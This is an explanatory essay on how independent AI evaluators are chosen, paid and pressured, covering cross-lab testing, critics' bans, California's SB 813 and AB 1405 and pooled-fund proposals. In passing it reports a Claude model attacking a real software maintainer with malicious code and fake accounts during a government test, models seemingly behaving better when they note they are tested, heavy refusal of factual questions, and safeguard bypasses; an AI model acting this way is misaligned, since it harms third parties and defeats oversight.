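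Someone could measure how much an evaluator softens its reports by comparing those on developers that can withdraw access with those on developers that can't. METR's list includes only three evaluations of models whose developers can't withdraw access, and those models differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's in many other ways. Comparing private reports with the public versions would be more informative, but only the evaluators and the developers have both. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that dependence on the industry's infrastructure compromises researchers even without explicit censorship. METR's admissions fit this argument, but they don't show how large the effect is.

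### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

A rival developer does not depend on its competitor for contracts, and it gains if customers learn of the competitor's faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot exercise in which each used its in-house alignment tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its safeguards to allow the testing, and in August they published separate reports of their results at the same time.

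Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to defeat their safeguards. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions.

Each company also published findings that were favorable to its competitor. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude was good at following its original instructions when a user tried to override them. If the two companies had only wanted to damage each other, they would probably have left these results out.

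However, the exchange was a mild test of mutual criticism. It covered models already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results appeared, so the findings about its older models did it little commercial harm. Participation was voluntary, and each company knew that the other was writing a report about it. Both therefore had a reason to be polite, as a commissioned evaluator does when it hopes to be invited back. The exchange also could not reveal a weakness that both companies' tests miss.

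Developers' access to their rivals' models is also fragile. In the same month, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety tests, but it would still decide whether to grant that access.

### An attack during a British government test

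In July 2026, during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In October, the institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

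Anthropic had sales and a reputation for safety to protect, but it called what Claude did "a severe form of dishonesty". It could have stressed instead that no ordinary customer would meet the test's conditions, because the test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute had let the model reach a real target, and it too could have tried to shift the blame, by stressing the model's conduct.

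The institute tested whether the model had attacked because it thought the target was part of the exercise. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often. When the institute asked separately about such an attack, the model often said that it would be harmful. With the replay, the institute tested a background assumption instead of arguing about it, which is the kind of check that Duhem's problem requires.

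Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Their behaviour may therefore have improved less than the attack rate suggests.

Both organisations condemned the model's conduct. Their agreement is more informative than agreement between two evaluators who want work from the same developer, because their interests partly conflicted. But the institute relies on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation, and both would look better if the public believed they understood the incident and had dealt with it openly. A critic with no connection to either would have been less inclined to spare them, though such a critic could not have replayed the scenario without access to the model under the same conditions.

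### Critics without an invitation

People who test AI systems without permission usually do so as customers, so the company can close their accounts. In January 2024 Gary Marcus and the artist Reid Southen reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned Southen after he shared his first results, and banned him again when he opened a new account and found more near-copies. He could still show readers the images he had, but each ban made it harder to continue the test.

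Critics also face legal pressure. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accuses the New York Times of Hacking ChatGPT* quotes the filing, in which OpenAI said that getting these examples took tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. According to PYMNTS's *New York Times Says OpenAI ‘Hacking’ Claim is ‘Bizarre’*, the newspaper replied that it had looked for copying and found it, and that the copying went far beyond the hundred or so examples in its complaint.

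OpenAI made this accusation in its own defence and did not sue the tester, but a researcher without the newspaper's lawyers might still hesitate to run a similar test after reading it. The number of attempts matters for estimating how often an ordinary reader would see a copied article, but much less for showing whether the model could reproduce one at all, which was part of the Times's aim.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, to commit to protecting good-faith evaluators from both lawsuits and account bans. Some developers already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security bugs, but the proposal's supporters objected that companies alone could decide what counted as good faith.

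Freedom to Tinker reports that many speakers at a workshop of researchers and company staff that October backed the call for such protections. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, described a more basic difficulty. Software security has rules for whom to tell about a fault and when, but someone who finds a fault in an AI model may not know whether to warn only its developer or also the companies that have built products on it.

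Developers have since adopted some of what critics wanted, such as bounties and free computing, but these mostly help people a developer has accepted. In November 2026 Adan and colleagues still listed loss of access and legal threats among the risks for researchers who probe AI models. Heron's critic needed Larkfield to leave her account open after she had embarrassed it, and a bounty would not have helped with that.

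### Developers' reasons for the limits

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. An evaluator may have weaker security than the company it examines. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March 2026 and that attackers later probed its public systems, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. A stolen key to an unreleased model with its safeguards off would be more dangerous. Working on site reduces this risk because evaluators can use the developer's own devices, as METR and Redwood did for the monitoring test.

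But an evaluator on site may see or overhear things unrelated to the assessment, and companies fear that their secrets will reach competitors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests making evaluators wait before they can join a rival. With a strict enough rule, an evaluator might pose less of a risk than an employee who can move to a competitor at once.

Lawsuits are another concern. The same paper mentions that a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites an evaluator may likewise create evidence that its opponents can use, a risk that a competitor avoids by inviting nobody. The concern is already a practical one, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what it called a loss of control, and cited the Hugging Face attack.

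Finally, a published finding can help people misuse the system. In 2025 US government testers found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers then combined them with another kind of attack and got past the safeguards about half the time. Publishing the method before OpenAI had fixed the product would have put users at risk.

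These are strong reasons to keep the details of an attack secret, at least until the developer has fixed the fault. They are weaker reasons to hide that a redaction exists or that a company has left a study, since neither fact would help a thief or a hacker much. They also don't explain why an evaluator should have four days instead of twenty. Developers may have commercial reasons to release quickly, but outside evaluation is supposed to withstand that pressure.

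### What critics and evaluators gain from alarm

Evaluators who refuse developers' money depend on other donors, who have views of their own. In its statement of purpose, METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems. People who find that plausible are presumably more likely to donate than people who find it absurd. If METR published only reassuring results for several years, some donors might decide their money would do more good elsewhere. METR's free computing and its donations therefore create opposite temptations, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly.

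Sincere beliefs can have a similar effect to financial incentives. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Someone who believes that may be quick to mistake ordinary confidentiality for a cover-up, but may also be willing to lose a job to expose a real one. We can't tell from his belief which happened at OpenAI.

Critics with an audience gain from a dramatic story, and a broken promise is more dramatic than a list of contract terms. The Times stood to gain far more than attention, because examples of copying could help it win damages. Readers should discount these critics' adjectives as they would a developer's, and give more weight to claims they can check, such as whether Apollo is allowed to read Slack messages.

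Evaluators who worry about AI sometimes publish findings that make it look less dangerous. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside the four companies did not yet have the means to make an unauthorised operation very hard to stop. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems don't cheat at their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, and called this really good news.

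## Laws and funding schemes meant to make evaluators independent

In October 2026 Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). METR usually takes no payment from developers, so changing who pays would not free it from this pressure. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide which evaluators get access, and the laws passed so far mostly leave that decision to developers.

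### Who chooses the evaluator, and who pays

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI evaluators on 9 September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations", which are evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies do not have to hire one, but those that do may pay it market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result of the assessment.

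The other law, whose text is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits. An ordinary audit fee does not count as a conflict of interest.

A ban on fees that depend on the result is worthwhile because such fees tempt the rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model to inflate ratings. But an auditor with a fixed fee may still want to please the client to win the next contract. California's approach also closely resembles Gujarat's original pollution audits, in which auditors needed a certificate and the regulator could ban dishonest ones. False reports there fell only after a reform that, among other things, stopped factories from choosing their auditors.

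Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American legislation in October 2026. They record who would approve evaluators under each law, but they record no rule under which anyone but the company would choose its evaluator, so three entries in the table are marked "apparently".

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028, or 1 May 2027 under a later order | Nothing of developers | The developer |
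| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027; auditors must register from 1 January 2029 | Registration and independence rules for auditors | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | A yearly outside audit of large developers, on catastrophic risks | Apparently the developer |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five approved evaluators | Apparently the company, from the approved list |
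| Federal FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in July 2026; not law | An assessment of very large developers every six months by licensed evaluators | Apparently the developer, from the licensed evaluators |

An executive order of 18 September set the earlier date for SB 813 and required the agency to finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The FRONTIER AI Act will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before the new one meets in January.

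Illinois is the only state in the table that requires developers to be audited. Its auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. If developers pay for the audits, "financially independent" can only mean that the auditor has no other financial tie to them.

Connecticut's list of five approved evaluators would not prevent evaluator shopping, because a company could try all five and use only the most favourable report. A favourable report would be valuable because companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits.

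California may go further. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations he had ordered in September from four outside experts. They want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also want the state to license evaluators and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. They recommend only that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to evaluators.

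None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. But the Becerra promise that CalMatters quotes covers incident reporting and the power to shut models down, and doesn't mention who assigns auditors.

### A compulsory pooled fund

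Kalkar and colleagues propose taking both the choice and the payment away from developers. Their pooled fund would work as follows:

1. A law obliges companies to pay in advance, with fees that depend on how much work their systems will need.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It sits inside the body that licenses evaluators but has its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators take part.
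3. Evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects the inadequate plans and compares the cost of the rest.
4. The company can challenge the committee's choice, but only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
5. The administrator pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work. A favourable result earns nothing extra, and neither does finding more failures.
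6. A protected reserve pays for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto.

Compulsory fees have precedents. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their trials. These cases show that a state can collect the money, but they are weak evidence that pooling it makes judgements more accurate, because public companies still choose their own auditors and drug companies still run the trials that the government reviews.

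Gujarat's reform is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues propose, and its success is the best evidence for their proposal. But the two schemes differ in ways that could matter. Gujarat assigned auditors by lottery, while the proposal would have a committee use its judgement. Gujarat also paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks, while the proposal would pay evaluators for faithfully carrying out an approved plan. A group that proposed to count Heron's refusals and did so carefully would earn its full fee even if the safeguards were easy to defeat, so the scheme relies heavily on the committee to recognise weak plans.

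Kalkar and colleagues include some checks on accuracy. The licensing body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and its record would affect its future assignments. Brundage and colleagues want something similar, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

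The proposal deals with Saurous's problem mainly through rules about withheld information, rather than through funding. If a company refused to hand over information, an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If information were still missing, the evaluator could report that there was not enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Larkfield would then gain nothing by keeping an evaluator away from the hurried patch, because withholding information could not earn it a pass.

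### An inspection association

Voluntary schemes have a longer history. After a steam boiler explosion killed someone at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund based on this example. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, an estimated $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the evaluators, and would rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long.

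Such a fund could be set up without legislation. But a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing, and the industry as a whole would still control an evaluator's income, even if no single company did. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, but the board depends on Meta to top up the trust.

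The comparison with boilers also leaves out how insurance changes the members' motives. If 20 owners share the cost of every explosion equally, and a lenient inspector passes one owner's faulty boiler, the other 19 will pay 95% of the damage if it explodes. Each owner therefore wants the others' boilers inspected strictly. AI developers have no such arrangement. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually reward companies for credible assessments, but they concede that this is hard when one failure could do damage worldwide, and they also want stronger liability laws. Without shared losses, the developers in an AI association might prefer lenient inspections for everyone.

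### Results that stay private

California's new laws do little about selective reporting. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, with a description of anything the auditor could not assess. Under SB 813, a recognised evaluator reports to the state each year on its methods and on changes in its funding. Neither law requires anyone to list the audits that a company has commissioned, so Larkfield could still hire several evaluators and mention only one.

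A pooled fund would largely solve this, since its administrator would know about every evaluation it paid for. Kalkar and colleagues also propose that evaluators record their questions, methods and the version of the system before testing begins. Each evaluation would end with a public statement of its overall result and limitations, and any unresolved dispute would stay visible in the assessment record. The evidence for registration is good, since the regulator's complete list of antidepressant trials exposed selective reporting, although it had not prevented the practice.

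Under this scheme, the full report would go to the company, the licensing body and, where necessary, a regulator or court, while the public would get much less. Other evaluators would see the relevant parts only if they sat on a panel settling a dispute about those parts. An outsider who wanted to check the statistics, as Gary Marcus did with OpenAI's biology study, would not have the information to do so. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would rather have evaluators share their work so that others can judge its quality, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This seems right for grading rules, sample sizes and analysis code, which rarely help an attacker, but not for working attacks on safeguards.

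### Shares, jobs and other ties

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose all financial relationships with developers, and want standard contract terms that would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Experiments suggest that readers don't discount advice enough when the adviser has a conflict of interest, so rules that remove conflicts are likely to work better than rules that require disclosure.

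Kalkar and colleagues endorse a 2025 proposal by Conrad Stosz and colleagues to exclude people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own part of it. A former employee who still held $2 million of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%.

The rule could exclude some of the best evaluators. Many people with the right skills used to work for developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that these former employees usually cannot sell their shares for some time. The rule also covers only the company under evaluation, so a person with shares in Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI and might profit from a damaging result.

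AB 1405 more broadly bars an auditor with any financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The state will have to decide which interests that covers. If Accenture's work at Anthropic counted as an audit under this law, its separate business of bringing Claude to customers would be an obvious one to consider.

AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept one only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. People who leave a company to become auditors must still wait 12 months before auditing it if their old job involved what they would be auditing.

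Auditors can also earn more from advice than from audits. Before Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate or fixing the faults they find there.

None of these rules would affect people who share a developer's outlook but own no part of the company. Miranda Bogen and colleagues, whom Kalkar and colleagues cite, describe evaluators and developers' staff who move in the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Forensic laboratories partly address this problem by slipping test cases with known answers into examiners' ordinary work. An AI evaluator could likewise receive a model with a planted weakness without knowing it was a test. That would reveal errors whatever their cause, including errors everyone else would make too.

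The people proposing these rules have interests too. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, and all three organisations could gain work if audits became compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations involved in evaluation and argue that independent evaluation should extend well beyond the leading developers. Both papers list these affiliations on the first page.

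### Several evaluators on equal terms

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter about standards for independent evaluation. They asked developers to admit several evaluation groups, give each group the same access as their own safety staff, and let the groups keep full editorial control.

Giving all evaluators the same access would make it harder for developers to retaliate against critics. A developer that gives one group better access than the rest can reduce that access after a harsh report and call this a change of partner. If all groups started with equal access, reducing a critic's access would mean openly treating it worse than the others.

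Adding more evaluators will not help much if they all work the same way. A developer that picks all of them may well pick groups that use the same quick method. It would be better to include a group with a different method and, as the economic models of disclosure suggest, at least one that would be glad to find a fault.

A pooled fund could arrange this, but it could also favour established groups. Its committee would consider demonstrated competence and past reviews, and the groups that developers have already invited have the most experience. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for new entrants and not favouring incumbents when several evaluators qualify. California's experts suggest a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. The service might let poorer evaluators run more tests, but the surcharge would also give developers a small extra reason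 to buy cheap audits.

### Objections and replies

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment, and that this can make it harder to win their support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind AB 1405, also worries about empty tests but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Evidence from Gujarat partly supports both views. Audits there were compulsory both before and after the reform. The original ones were often close to worthless and the reformed ones were far more accurate, so the requirement itself does not seem to have been the problem. However, the reform did not make factories welcome their auditors, and an evaluator who needs engineers to explain a complicated system may depend on goodwill more than someone measuring waste water.

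The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" when it was still a bill, because there were no agreed objective standards for judging auditors. According to Citizen Portal, it warned that a registry without standards would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust". The criticism is fair, because the registry could make a poor auditor look official. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in requirements as methods improve and have evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists.

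A company would also have reason to influence a body that assigns evaluators, because it could then obtain lenient ones for years. To guard against this, Kalkar and colleagues propose separate governance, recusal rules and a yearly public audit of the fund. These are sensible, but Gujarat relied on a simpler safeguard, a lottery that nobody could influence. A committee could combine the two approaches by deciding which evaluators were qualified and then drawing lots among them. This would help little where only one or two groups had the skills.

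Political bias is harder to deal with than financial conflicts, because evaluators can sell their shares before an evaluation but cannot similarly set aside their beliefs about whether AI is likely to kill everyone. An earlier draft of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a separate commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law gives the work to an existing state agency. A governor friendly or hostile to the industry might influence whom the agency recognises. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield the licensing body from changes of government. They would also have lawmakers decide which risks matter, so that evaluators could not impose their own priorities. But they acknowledge that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones, and they call for more research.

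Complying is hardest for small evaluators. AB 1405 requires auditors to submit a written operating procedure, keep their records for at least ten years and pay a yearly fee, which may not exceed the cost of running the scheme. Licensed accountants can satisfy the law's independence rules by following their profession's existing ones, which gives accounting firms an advantage. Kalkar and colleagues would require less paperwork from small groups and let them bid jointly, with one lead organisation responsible for the work. Heron's uninvited critic would probably not have to register, because she tests the model's answers and does not audit the company's compliance. She would gain nothing from these schemes, since neither California law nor the proposed fund would restore her account.

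Developers object that more evaluators means more people who could leak their secrets. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the licensing body would check evaluators' security, confidential material could stay in controlled environments, and anyone who mishandled it could lose their licence and face legal action. They acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is enough. Companies will resist giving access if there is too little, but can use secrecy to hide a bad result if there is too much. SB 813 offers a modest compromise for evaluators' own yearly reports. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Readers would need this rule most for findings about a particular AI system, but the law does not apply it to those.
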